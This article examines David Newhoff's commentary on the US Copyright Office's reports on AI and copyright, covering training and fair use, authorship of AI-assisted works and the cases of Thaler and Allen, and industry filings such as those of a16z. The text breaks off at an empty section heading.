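# David Newhoff's commentary on the US Copyright Office reports on AI and copyright

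## Newhoff and the Copyright Office's 2023 inquiry into AI

David Newhoff is an American writer on copyright who runs a blog called The Illusion of More. He studied film and worked for more than twenty years as a film and video editor, director, writer and producer. In late 2023 he told Stephanie Drawdy, a lawyer who hosts the podcast *Warfare of Art & Law*, that he became interested in copyright around 2011, during the fight in Congress over the anti-piracy bills SOPA and PIPA. A friend of his headed the Copyright Alliance, which lobbies for copyright owners, at the time, and Newhoff did a little work for it. His book *Who Invented Oscar Wilde?* (2020) is about the portrait that led the Supreme Court to accept copyright in photographs. The Court had to decide whether a machine-made picture could have a human author. Newhoff acknowledges that he is not a lawyer. He also has a business interest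 in copyright registration because he co-founded RightsClick, whose software helps artists register their works.

The US Copyright Office, part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights, and its head, the Register of Copyrights, advises Congress. Its reports do not bind courts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office's AI Training Report* (2026) that such a report can have at most persuasive weight. Some critics would give it less. Joe Mullin wrote in a June 2026 post on the technology blog Techdirt that the Office has not been neutral in policy debates.

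A copyright gives its owner several exclusive rights. The one at issue in AI training is the right to reproduce the work, because developers copy existing works in the course of building a model from them. The usual defence is fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying. Courts judge it case by case on four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
- the nature of the copied work, whether more factual or more creative;
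- how much of the work the user took;
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value.

The Office began its AI study in March 2023 and on 30 August published a Notice of Inquiry with more than thirty questions for the public. First comments were due on 30 October and replies in December. The Office received more than 10,000 comments, from every state and 67 countries, according to its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). It then released three reports. Part 1, on digital replicas of people's voices and appearance, came out on 31 July 2024. Part 2, on whether anyone can hold copyright in works made with generative AI (systems that produce text, images, music or video on request), followed on 29 January 2025. Part 3, on AI training, came out as a "pre-publication version" on 9 May 2025. According to the Office's web page *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*,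 a final version will follow with no substantive changes.

### Newhoff's answers

Newhoff answered more than a dozen of the questions and posted the answers on The Illusion of More. He told Drawdy he was "just arrogant enough" to think he had something to offer, and he skipped questions outside his competence. Some answers covered authorship, registration and fair use, the subjects of the Office's two 2025 reports. The others covered licensing, records, liability and artistic style.

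Newhoff opposed a compulsory licence for AI training, which would let anyone use a work at a rate set by law, whether or not the owner agrees. Songwriters are already subject to such a licence, and he held that it devastated their livelihoods once streaming arrived. He said in the interview that the people who designed it could not have anticipated Spotify. AI was at least as hard to predict in 2023, and he expected any statute passed then to lock in terms that would later prove inadequate for authors. He gave no figures for the songwriters' losses and did not separate the licence's effect from streaming's other effects on music, but his argument about timing does not depend on either.

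Newhoff wanted the law to require AI developers and the people who assemble datasets to keep and disclose training records, with real penalties if they didn't. He was thinking of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that protects online platforms from damages over their users' infringements if they take the material down on notice. Newhoff thought technology companies had complied with it in bad faith, so he called any new offer of a liability shield in exchange for compliance a waste of time.

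Newhoff argued that a user who knowingly makes an infringing work with AI is the direct infringer. The developer may be secondarily liable, meaning liable for someone else's copying, if the output copies or closely resembles a whole work used to train the model. He took the Marvel character Daredevil as his example. If a developer trains a system on Daredevil and the system later produces Daredevil, the developer could be directly liable for the copying during training and secondarily liable for failing to prevent the output. The direct liability assumes that the training copy was not fair use, which was in dispute. Newhoff saw no reason to treat open-source models, which anyone can download and run, differently.

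In one answer, Newhoff discussed users who copy nobody, or at least do not know that they have. Resemblance infringes a copyright only if it results from copying, so two illustrators who happen to draw the same picture each own their own, a rule known as independent creation. Defendants rarely admit copying, so an owner usually proves it by showing that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are "substantially similar". Newhoff argued that generative AI could upset both tests. A model produces probable results, so popular requests may yield thousands or millions of images that look alike. Suppose a user who has never heard of the artist Karla Ortiz gets a picture very like one of hers. The user had no access to her work and can plead independent creation, even if the developer had access because the training data included it.

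Newhoff predicted that what had been a historical oddity could become "rampant". A copyright owner in Ortiz's position might then have a good case only against the developer, and would need the training records to make it. The courts have not yet tested this prediction much. *AI and copyright* (2026), by the law firm Clifford Chance, found that as of July 2026 no US court had given a final decision on liability in a generative AI case, even at first instance.

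Style raised a different problem, because copyright does not protect it. A user may ask an AI for a picture "in the style of" a living illustrator and get one that infringes no copyright, while the illustrator loses the commission. Newhoff wanted to keep that copyright rule and address the harm through a federal right of publicity, a right to control the use of one's name and likeness. He counted 25 states with such laws, none of which covered imitation of style by AI. He wanted the federal statute to protect everyone, not only celebrities, to reach beyond commercial advertising, and to leave room for protected speech such as biographical films. He also considered amending the Copyright Act along the lines of the Visual Artists Rights Act, which gives some artists limited rights over the treatment of their work. But he thought a new law would be easier to write and would better suit a country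 with little tradition of moral rights.

Newhoff admitted that it is hard to draw the line between a picture "in the style of" an artist and one merely "reminiscent of" the artist. He suggested treating a prompt that names the artist roughly as courts treat access to a copied work. That would catch careless users, but anyone who described the style without naming the artist would escape unless a court was willing to judge the resemblance itself. Part 1 of the Office's report later recommended a federal law on digital replicas. This matches Newhoff's position on voice and likeness, but the realistic copying of a person's voice or face is a much narrower target than style.

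### Andreessen Horowitz and the case for free training

Technology companies and their investors told the Office that training needed no permission. Newhoff objected particularly to the comments of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

a16z (2023) started from an account of what training does. A developer needs an enormous quantity of text or images, most of it under copyright, but the model is not a warehouse of those works. The training process extracts facts and statistical patterns from a great many examples, and nobody can own a fact or a pattern. Outputs, the firm added, are seldom substantially similar to any one work in the training data. It cited research that found memorisation rates of roughly 1% in models trained on data from which the researchers had removed duplicates.

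Next, a16z argued that investors had put "billions and billions of dollars" into AI over a decade or more, on the understanding that the law allowed whatever copying was necessary to extract statistical facts. Imposing liability now, it said, "will either kill or significantly hamper" the development of models. The largest companies could perhaps afford licences but start-ups could not, so competition would suffer. It added that because China was also building AI, an American retreat would endanger national security as well as the economy.

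Like Newhoff, a16z opposed compulsory licensing, but he feared that it would pay authors too little and the firm feared that it would pay them too much. The firm thought such a scheme unworkable because the Office already struggled to route royalties to the owners of some 25 million musical works, and AI training involves billions of works, many with no identifiable owner. It also thought that any payment large enough to matter to authors would cost developers tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Because the firm called voluntary licensing impossible as well, its position left authors with no payment.

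In its filing, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote that "No one should have the 'right' to object" to the training of a model on their work. Newhoff responded in *AI "Training" Still an Open Copyright Question* on The Illusion of More. He conceded that the Office had invited the remark by asking an odd question about creators who no longer own the copyright in their work. But he objected to the association's reason, that letting owners refuse would deprive developers of data and keep small firms out. He replied that the cost of compliance has no bearing on whether somebody has infringed.

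The News Media Alliance (2023), which represents news publishers, disputed the technical premise in its reply comments. It maintained that the copying is neither fleeting nor confined to facts, and that models can retain enough of the expressive works in their training data to embody them. The 1% figure does not refute this, because by a16z's own description developers train language models on nearly all written language, and a small share of that is a lot of text. A court had also begun to consider the question. On 30 October 2023, the day comments closed, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of a class action by visual artists against AI companies but allowed Sarah Andersen's claim of direct infringement against Stability AI to proceed, because she had plausibly alleged illegal copying during training.

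### Newhoff's reply, and whether it holds

Newhoff answered a16z in November 2023 with an angry post, *With AI, Big Tech Is No Longer Pretending to Care*. He pointed out that Adobe, IBM and Microsoft were promising to defend customers against infringement claims over AI output. In his account, a developer trains on millions of works without permission, sells the system to businesses that would otherwise hire the creators of those works, and then protects those businesses when the creators sue. He compared this to looting a neighbourhood and putting up legal barriers to stop the residents from recovering their goods.

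Newhoff replied to a16z's plea about investors' expectations that a free market guarantees nobody success, and that a business model built on a potential liability is the investor's problem. This seems right as far as it goes, because a16z cited no judgment before 2023 that had approved the training of generative models, only older cases on other technologies. Investors who rely on an analogy take the risk that a court will reject it.

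He dismissed the national security argument with a single expletive in capitals. He wrote that defence work on AI would go ahead whether or not anyone built a commercial system to make songs and pictures. That is a fair answer for picture generators but a weaker one for large language models, because developers use the same model for poems and everything else, and a16z was asking for freedom to train general systems. But the firm's evidence was thin. It relied on a paper about Pentagon strategy to link AI to defence. The paper lists learning machines and network-enabled autonomous weapons among the priorities, but a16z did not explain why either would need unlicensed novels or photographs.

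Newhoff objected that the paragraphs under a16z's fair use heading "cite no authority" for fair use and come close to arguing instead that there was no infringement to excuse. If that is the argument, he wrote, fair use should not come up.

The statement about authority is wrong. Under that heading a16z quoted the Supreme Court in *Stewart v. Abend* on the purpose of fair use, then relied on three appeal court decisions: *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (image search), *Authors Guild v. Google* (scanning millions of books for a search tool) and *Sony v. Connectix* (software that imitates a games console). In each, a company had copied whole works to build a new product, and the court found fair use. One may think these cases a poor match for generative AI, as Newhoff soon argued about the Google decision in another post, but that is a different complaint from saying that a16z had no cases.

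The charge of confusion has more merit. Arguing non-infringement means denying that anything protected by copyright was taken, while arguing fair use means claiming that the law permits the taking. a16z combined the two, arguing that training exploits no protectable expression, so it affects no legitimate interest of the owner and "for that reason" is fair use. But the precedents combine them too. Connectix copied Sony's software to reach the functional parts that copyright does not cover, and the court ruled the copying fair use because of that purpose. Defendants can also argue both points in the alternative. The Copia Institute, a think tank connected with Techdirt, did choose non-infringement over fair use in its filing. In *Wherein The Copia Institute Tells The Copyright Office There's No Place*, it objected to relying on fair use at all, on the grounds that doing so concedes that reading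 a work could be an infringement that needs excusing.

Newhoff missed a better criticism of a16z's fair use section. The Office had asked how to apply to training the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, which tightened the test for a new purpose under the first factor. It had also asked how to measure harm to the market under the fourth factor. a16z stated that the section responded to those questions, but it discussed neither the *Warhol* decision nor the possibility that AI output might reduce the market for the works used in training.

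### The video recorder defence

Late in 2023 Newhoff addressed a claim he had seen in the filings and on social media, that the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Sony v. Universal* should protect AI companies from secondary liability. Film studios had sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder over copying by its customers. The Court held that recording a programme to watch later was fair use, that the machine therefore had substantial lawful uses, and that Sony was not liable merely for selling it to people who might also infringe. TechNet, a trade association, argued along similar lines in its 2023 comments to the Office, opposing liability for developers of tools with a very wide range of legitimate uses.

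In *Generative AI is a lot Like a Video Tape Recorder, No?* Newhoff first distinguished the recorder from generative AI, noting that Sony did not build it by feeding it millions of films and that it did not make new ones. He then argued that the judges in 1984 were considering a finished product with a known purpose, whereas nobody could yet say what a given AI system was for. He asked readers to imagine Sony coming to court with a box of parts, unsure what the parts would do, and asking for a favourable ruling anyway.

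Newhoff conceded, though, that most AI output is or will be non-infringing. This is a large concession because the Sony rule depends on whether a product is capable of substantial lawful use. He tried to limit its effect by tying the rule to "time-shifting", the particular fair use that the Court had found, and he saw no equivalent in AI. But the Court also counted recording that programme owners did not object to, so the lawful uses need not be fair uses.

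His last argument is the strongest. Sony lost control of a recorder once it was sold, while an AI company runs a service that it can change every day. It can license its training material or adjust the system to stop infringing outputs, and Newhoff thought it might have a duty to do so. Ben Anderson came to a similar view in a 2025 note in an NYU law journal, arguing that the Sony rule may protect developers, but only if they have no continuing relationship with their users and do nothing else that shows an intent to encourage infringement. By that reasoning, a company that runs a chatbot is exposed to liability, while one that publishes a model for download and has no further involvement may not be. Open source could therefore matter, contrary to what Newhoff had told the Office. This reasoning also creates an awkward incentive, because the continuing relationship that exposes a company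 to liability also lets it send out improvements.

*Copyright Liability On LLMs Should Mostly Fall On The Prompter, Not The Service*, a Techdirt post, takes the opposite view. It builds on the Sony rule to put most of the responsibility on the user who writes the prompt. According to the Mass Law Blog, OpenAI and Microsoft soon afterwards relied on Sony, the Betamax decision, in their motions to dismiss the *New York Times* suit over ChatGPT.

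The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, went further and asked the Office to extend Section 230 to some infringement claims against AI companies. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from suits over what their users post but excludes intellectual property claims, so Congress would have had to change it. In *The Campaign to Defend Generative AI*, Newhoff took the request as a sign that the industry wanted blanket immunity, not just to win a few lawsuits.

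### Is AI output lawful competition?

In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported on a roundtable with creative workers. The FTC suggested that training on protected work without consent, or selling output that mimics a creator's style, voice or likeness, might be an unfair method of competition. Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Matthew Sag and Christopher Sprigman, objected. They wrote that competition always lowers what producers can earn, whether they make novels and paintings or cars and groceries. They argued that AI outputs that are not substantially similar to any work in the system's training data infringe nobody's rights and are "lawful competition" for those works. In their view, the FTC should not use its own statute to overrule copyright law on what counts as fair.

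Newhoff replied in *Things We Don't Need: Generative AI*. He took the passage to mean that displacing human authors does not matter and should even be welcomed. He also rejected the word "competition". Publishers compete to some extent, he argued, but no novelist wants every reader's exclusive attention in the way that Meta wants every user's eyes on its platforms. Artists depend on one another and on a varied market that copyright helps sustain.

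The professors claimed that copyright law gives an owner no grounds for complaint when an output is not similar enough to infringe. They did not say that displacement does not matter. Newhoff noted that two of the lawsuits then pending, by the *New York Times* and by the music publisher Concord, offered evidence of outputs that were similar enough, but the professors' claim does not cover such outputs. His remarks about how artists live with one another may well be true, but they do not show that a non-infringing picture is unlawful.

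Newhoff had a better answer in the same post but gave it little emphasis. Many people at the roundtable, including voice actors and screenwriters for hire, own no copyright in their work, so copyright law cannot fully determine what is fair to them, and the FTC is responsible for addressing unfairness. On the narrower question of whether training infringes copyright, he and the professors agreed that the courts should decide.

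In his answers to the Office, Newhoff had already accepted that protecting creative jobs from new technology is not in itself copyright's task. He went further in January 2024, in *Recent AI Copyright Lawsuits Are About More than Compensation for Authors*, where he described US copyright law as "not quite designed" to meet the whole threat. The law protects works against specific kinds of infringement, so much would depend on whether training violates the reproduction right. He thought the *Times* had the strongest case yet against an AI developer, because it could show ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. He was much more nervous about the chances of the nonfiction authors who sued OpenAI and Microsoft in the same weeks, who had no such side-by-side evidence.

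## The January 2025 report on copyright in AI-assisted work

Copyright in the United States arises automatically when somebody fixes an original work on paper, film or a disk. But an American author must register the work with the Copyright Office before suing, and courts presume from the registration certificate that the copyright is valid. So the Office's examiners faced the question of who owns what an AI produces before most judges did.

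Two applicants brought the question of copyright in AI-generated images to the Copyright Office. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named as its author the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built. The Office issued its final refusal in February 2022. Kris Kashtanova wrote the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and used the image generator Midjourney for the pictures. In February 2023 the Office limited Kashtanova's registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of words and images, excluding the images themselves.

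The following month the Office issued guidance for other applicants. If a work contained more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, the applicant had to disclose it, briefly describe the human contribution, and exclude the AI-generated material from the claim.

### Newhoff's objections in 2023

Newhoff agreed that only human beings can be authors, but he thought the guidance muddled. In *Let's Stop Analogizing Human Creators to Machines*, on The Illusion of More, he wrote that the Office was taking the unprecedented step of asking how a work was made. Until then it had looked for a modicum of originality and had generally not cared about tools or methods. Now an applicant had to work out which parts of a picture came from the machine, and an examiner had to assess the answer, although neither was likely to be a copyright lawyer. He noted that many independent authors already had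 trouble deciding whether their work counted as "published".

In his answers to the Notice of Inquiry that October, Newhoff proposed a checkbox instead. Applicants would state whether the work contained any AI-generated material, subject to the existing penalty for knowingly false statements. Courts would separate human from machine expression if a dispute required it.

The question was older than Newhoff thought. In 1965 Abraham Kaminstein, then Register of Copyrights, was already asking whether a computer had merely assisted an author or had itself conceived and executed the work. Disclaimers are even older, since application forms asked for the "New Matter in This Version" as early as 1909, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a lawsuit over a Midjourney picture. Anyone who registers a translation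 must still exclude the original. But Newhoff's practical complaint still holds, because a translator knows which words are whose, while a person's contribution to an AI image may be, as he put it, "subtly intertwined" with the machine's.

The Copyright Act requires the Register to refuse claims to material that copyright does not cover. A court would learn from the checkbox that a work contained AI material, but the certificate would not show which parts the presumption of validity covered, so an accused copier would have to litigate to find out.

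### A machine as author

Thaler challenged the refusal in court. He relied mainly on work made for hire, the rule that treats an employer as the author of what an employee makes on the job. Companies had been authors under this rule for over a century, so he argued that the law already accepted non-human authors and that the Creativity Machine was the equivalent of his employee.

Newhoff replied on The Illusion of More that Thaler wanted the court to read the Copyright Act strictly, because it nowhere says an author must be human, but also metaphorically, so that software could count as an employee. Federal employment law lists who counts as a "person", from individuals to unincorporated organisations, and the list does not include machines. Newhoff argued that a company can own a copyright, but only after a human has made the work. He imagined a circus whose elephant paints a picture. The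 circus owns the elephant but cannot claim the painting as a work made for hire, because an elephant has no rights to transfer and has signed no contract. He thought the question of whether a machine is conscious enough to make choices was fine to discuss over drinks but irrelevant in law.

Newhoff correctly expected Thaler to lose. In March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the refusal. It relied on the wording of the Act, under which copyright lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and some rights pass to a widow, widower or children. The court ruled that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being", which is close to Newhoff's answer about companies. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). People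 on both sides of the debate had asked it to clarify the law (IPWatchdog, *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image*, 2026).

Thaler claimed no human contribution at all, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much would be enough. Newhoff had told the Office that a person using generative AI could certainly be an author if they contributed the same modicum of originality that the law requires of a photographer or painter. He argued that the AI's developer could not be the author, because scraping tens of millions of works from the internet is too indiscriminate to count as creative selection, let alone as authorship of everything the model later produces.

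### How the Office reasoned

In the Part 2 report, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that existing law could handle copyright in AI-assisted work. It began with the rules that copyright protects expression, not ideas, and that an author is the person who turns an idea into fixed expression. The photographer of the Oscar Wilde portrait, the subject of Newhoff's book, qualified as an author in 1884 even though he used a machine, because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the draperies.

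Using AI as an assistant therefore does not affect copyright in the work. For example, film companies use it to make actors look younger, sound engineers use it to mix tracks, and writers use it to sketch outlines that they then write up themselves. The same software may assist one person and replace the creative work of another, so copyright depends on how each person uses it.

The Office compared prompts to instructions given to a hired artist or programmer, and courts have repeatedly held that describing what you want does not make you an author. There is an exception when the other party merely transcribes. In one case, a court treated a man as the author because the printer who followed his detailed directions for combining a set of maps had not changed the substance of his expression. The Office found that current AI systems do much more than transcribe. It asked Google's Gemini for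 a cat in glasses and a robe, smoking a pipe and reading the Sunday newspaper, and added details about light and focus. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. Gemini determined the cat's breed, pose and expression, and put the newspaper in a human hand. Entering the same prompt again produced a very different cat.

Revising the prompt hundreds of times does not help establish copyright either, because copyright does not protect effort as such. The Office considers each new attempt a "re-rolling" of the dice, which gives the user more pictures to choose from but no more control over any of them.

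Some commenters replied that choosing an output is itself creative, drawing on an old idea called "authorship by adoption". In a 1951 case about engravings, an appeals court had suggested that if a clap of thunder makes an artist's hand slip, the artist may adopt the result and own it. The Office answered that picking one output from options the user did not control is not authorship. It cited the law professor Daniel Gervais, who compared this to someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset and does not become a painter by finding one.

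The Office did recognise human authorship in two situations. The first is when a person's own work remains visible in the output. Kashtanova made a line drawing of a masked face with roses and had an AI system render it realistically. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing that were still visible. The second is when a person creatively alters the output or arranges it with other material, as in *Zarya of the Dawn*. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough.

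The reasoning is weakest on this last point. Midjourney lets a user mark a region of a picture and regenerate it with a new prompt, and the Office accepted that such tools can give users control over where individual elements go. Yet each regional change is another prompt with an unpredictable result. A user who revises a picture patch by patch may get a copyright in the arrangement, even though one who revises the whole picture 600 times gets none. The distinction is defensible because placing elements is a traditional part of composition, but it will be hard to apply.

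### Newhoff's verdict and his advice

In February 2025, Newhoff welcomed the report in *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, published on The Illusion of More. He called it "sound guidance for the moment" while the courts worked through the first cases. He agreed with the Office about authorship by adoption, which he likened to claiming copyright in something one has found. As a creator, he was glad that the Office had distinguished assistive from generative AI. He thought it unacceptable to protect all generated material by default while "AI slop" flooded the market.

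Newhoff advised applicants registering a work to claim what they made and disclaim what the AI made. He would not mention AI used to correct colours or check grammar. He conceded that the distinction is less clear when an AI suggests whole paragraphs and the writer copies them in. He thought this was arguably generation rather than assistance, but that courts, not the Office, should decide where one becomes the other.

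Newhoff cited *Unicolors v. H&M* for applicants worried about making a mistake. In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that an innocent mistake on an application, including a mistake about the law, does not void the registration. But in 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude someone else's work. Applicants who have read the Office's guidance will also find it harder to plead ignorance.

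Suppose a photographer takes a portrait against a brick wall and uses AI to correct the colours. This is assistive use. The pose, light and framing are still the photographer's, and the copyright application need not mention AI. The photographer then types "misty pine forest at dawn", and the software replaces the wall with a forest. The AI has now determined expressive elements such as the trees, the mist and the depth of the scene, which fill much of the picture. The photographer should claim the photograph and exclude the generated background.

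A photographer who puts an AI-generated forest behind a sitter loses little copyright protection. Copying the whole portrait still infringes, because it copies the photographer's image of the sitter, but anyone may cut out the forest and use it. The photographer probably cannot claim the combination as an arrangement, since a sitter and a backdrop are only two elements. Painting over the forest by hand could add something protectable.

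The boundary between the two steps is unclear. Even if the photographer had only removed a passer-by, the software would have had to generate the bricks behind him. Commenters cited removing unwanted people from a scene as an example of assistive use, and nobody would think of disclaiming a few bricks. The difference between the bricks and the forest is largely one of degree, and the Office set no threshold.

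Newhoff's approval in 2025 is only partly consistent with his earlier objections. He had always held that machine output deserves no copyright, that authors should not lose protection for using ordinary tools, and that courts should decide the hard cases, and the Office now agreed with him on all three. But it kept the duty to disclaim. In 2023 he had called asking independent artists to separate their work from the machine's a dubious enterprise, and in 2025 he told them to do so in good faith. He did not return to the checkbox or to the burden on examiners. *Unicolors* may explain the change of tone, because a confusing form matters less if the law excuses honest errors, but the decision does not reduce the burden on examiners.

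### The case for protecting prompts

The day after the report came out, the economist Joshua Gans, in *The US Copyright Office is Anti-Prompt*, proposed the much simpler rule of granting copyright whenever a human claims to be the author. Gans had been in a group of economists who advised the Office on AI. He argued that almost every digital work now has some AI in it, even a photograph that a phone picked as the best frame from a burst, so any attempt to draw a line creates many new problems.

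Gans also found the Office inconsistent about luck. It had explained that a wildlife photographer earns copyright by choosing the angle, location, speed and exposure. Gans pointed to prize-winning comic photographs of animals, taken with autofocus cameras, in which the joke was pure chance. But if an AI produces something funny by chance, the person who wrote the prompt gets no copyright. He also argued that generating hundreds of images and finding the good one takes work and judgment, and that fewer people will bother if anyone can copy the result.

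The point about luck is a good one, and Newhoff had partly made it himself in 2023, when he wrote that copyright had always tolerated "dumb luck" but presumed a human author behind it. One can answer that even a lucky photographer chose where to point the camera, and that this choice shows in the picture, whereas a prompt affects the picture only through the system's interpretation. The incentive argument is weaker, because Gans accepted that AI makes creative work far cheaper to produce and that people need less protection as an incentive to make cheaper work.

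Newhoff had considered a rule like Gans's, under which the Office would keep registering works without asking how they were made. It appealed to him because some professional artists' AI images seemed so well made that the artists must have shaped them. But he feared that as more works appeared with little or no human creativity, such a rule could undermine the basis of copyright. The Office's test is less favorable to those artists than his view was then, because a striking picture does not prove that the user controlled its details.

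Jason Allen is asking a court to reject that test. His picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026). He entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, chose one image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. Romano Law, citing court filings, reported that the work took more than 100 hours. The U.S. Copyright Office told the court that his application did not disclose the use of AI and that the examiner learned of it from press coverage. The examiner accepted that the retouching added new authorship and offered to register the picture if Allen disclaimed the Midjourney image. He refused, lost two requests for reconsideration, and sued in federal court in Colorado in September 2024.

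Allen compares Midjourney to a camera and relies on the Oscar Wilde case, according to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren’t Enough*. He says that the Office accepts accidents in photography but demands precise control from people who use AI. Samuelson, Sag and Sprigman, the professors with whom Newhoff had quarrelled over competition, support him. They told the Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make its writer the author. But the Office took Allen's more than 600 attempts as a sign that he could not control what Midjourney drew. He also declined to show the examiner his prompts and described them only in general terms, even though his claim depends on how much they determined the image.

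The applicant's dealings with the Office still support part of Newhoff's 2023 warning. The examiner asked for the prompts, then for the original image and an account of the edits, and the Office reviewed the matter twice more. It can hardly do this for many of the roughly half a million applications it examines each year. Most applicants, however, do not contest its decisions. The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI material by January 2025 and, by its own account, thousands a year later.

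Both sides had finished their written arguments by spring 2026, but the court had still not ruled in July. Its decision may settle less than either side hopes. The government argues that the judge must accept the Office's findings about Midjourney if substantial evidence supports them, and a win for Allen might only require the Office to look at his case more closely, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) explained.

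A newer lawsuit tests Newhoff's old objection more directly. Ankit Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and had an AI program repaint it in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused registration in 2023 because, unlike *Rose Enigma*, the result did not clearly show the human work that had gone into it. Sahni sued in California in May 2026. Allen could have disclaimed one image and kept his edits, but IP & Media Law Updates found it unclear what Sahni could disclaim, since the photograph is his and the AI's brushwork runs throughout it.

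## The May 2025 report on AI training and fair use

Developers who train a model on works without a licence usually depend on fair use, which they have to prove. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office predicted that only some training would qualify. It expected the first and fourth fair use factors, the purpose of the use and its effect on the market, to matter most.

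Under the first factor, courts ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning it has a new purpose or character. The Office thought that training a general model on a large and varied dataset would often be transformative. It contrasted copies of the detective novel *The Big Sleep* with a language model that can translate emails and correct grammar. But it treated the question as one of degree. If a developer trains a model further on a cartoon series so that it can draw the characters, the use is hardly transformative. Training a model on sound recordings to make new recordings is "at best, modestly transformative", because the new recordings are meant for the same listeners. Using the same model to remove distortion would be more transformative. Developers can also strengthen their case with filters that stop a model from reproducing the works it was trained on.

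Under the fourth factor, the Office counted lost sales, lost licence fees and a new kind of harm called market dilution. As an example of dilution, it said that if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, readers will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones used in training, even if no AI novel copies any of them. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory" but noted that the statute refers to the "effect" on the market without limiting the kind of effect. It added that imitating an author's style may also harm the author's market, although copyright does not protect style.

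The Office gave no sales figures for romance novels. Its main real-world example was a musician charged with collecting more than $10 million in royalties on thousands of AI-generated songs. Prosecutors alleged that he had streamed the songs fraudulently, so the case shows how fraud can take money from a royalty pool, not that listeners were abandoning human musicians.

### What the Office took from Newhoff

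The section on dilution opens with commenters who supported the idea, including Newhoff. The Office called him "Professor David Newhoff", apparently by mistake, and cited his 2023 filing in footnote 369. It quoted his view that when generative AI does not produce market substitutes, it mainly threatens "authors and future authorship", and that a threat to authorship cannot, by definition, promote its progress.

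The Office reported this point without adopting it. It grouped Newhoff with the Copyright Alliance and the Association of American Publishers, described the objections of Meta and others, and then gave its own view without mentioning him. It agreed with him that harm can count even if no output copies a particular work, but based this on lost sales, diluted royalties and the wording of the statute rather than on the purpose of copyright, as he had. It came closest to his reasoning in a later passage on public benefits, where it said that a greater volume of production does not necessarily serve copyright's goals.

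The Office also stopped quoting Newhoff just before his conclusion. In the next sentence of the full answer, which is on The Illusion of More, he says the fair use defence should therefore be "unavailable" to the developer. The Office could not have endorsed that, since it expected some developers to succeed with the defence.

### An argument from the purpose of copyright

Newhoff's argument has four steps:

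1. The Constitution allows copyright in order to promote progress, which for Newhoff means encouraging people to create new expression.
2. Generative AI may reduce the number of working authors, now and in future, without copying any one work.
3. Something that threatens authorship cannot promote authorship.
4. Fair use is supposed to serve copyright's purpose, so it should not excuse the copying on which such a system depends.

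Courts do weigh the fair use factors in light of copyright's purposes, so Newhoff could reasonably start there. But his third step is true by definition only if the threat is the technology's only effect. Photography took work from portrait painters and also produced a new kind of author, as Newhoff knew from writing a book on the subject. Whether AI will displace more authorship than it adds is a factual question, and in his second step Newhoff claims only that it may do harm.

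Oddly, Newhoff's argument is also formally harsher on the less infringing product. He told the Office that existing case law, including the ordinary fourth-factor inquiry, is enough if an AI does produce market substitutes. A developer whose system makes substitutes could therefore still argue fair use, while one whose system makes none could not, though Newhoff presumably expected the first developer to lose anyway.

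### *Google Books*, *Warhol* and human learning

Newhoff supported the argument by attacking the precedents that developers rely on. In *The Generative AI Fair Use Defense Under Google Books*, on The Illusion of More, he argued that Google's scanning was fair because it gave people information about the books that they could not otherwise get, whereas training "informs" only the machine. In his view, an image generator makes pictures that look like Renaissance paintings without helping its user learn about Renaissance painting.

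Newhoff admitted in a footnote that he was oversimplifying what AI can do. People do use language models to learn about books, and the Office cited answering questions about 20th-century literature as an example of a transformed purpose. His distinction works better for systems that only make music or pictures.

The *Warhol* case concerned Andy Warhol's silkscreen of the musician Prince, based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Supreme Court held that licensing the silkscreen to a magazine served substantially the same purpose as the photograph, and that adding new meaning did not by itself favour fair use. Newhoff read the decision as requiring some comment, or "critical bearing", on the work copied. He told the Office that few if any developers could claim that training meets this requirement. He also dismissed *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Court allowed Google to reuse software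 code, as a decision about computer programs only.

But in his post on *Google Books*, Newhoff accepted that courts use a separate framework for tools with a new purpose, and Google did not have to comment on the books it scanned. Training belongs under that framework, so the lack of comment on the copied works does not by itself rule out fair use. The Office drew a more useful lesson from *Warhol*, that a court must consider the ultimate purpose of the copying and not just the act itself.

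Some technology companies compared training to the way people learn. Newhoff wrote in 2023 that anyone who said this should be sent to "the break-out session on sci-fi", because law has only ever been about human beings. The Office also rejected the comparison, for better reasons. Fair use does not allow a student to copy every book in a library, so the comparison would not excuse AI developers even if it were exact. People also keep only imperfect impressions of what they read, while training uses perfect copies and produces a model that can generate material at superhuman speed and scale.

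### Uncopyrightable output and the exception for tools

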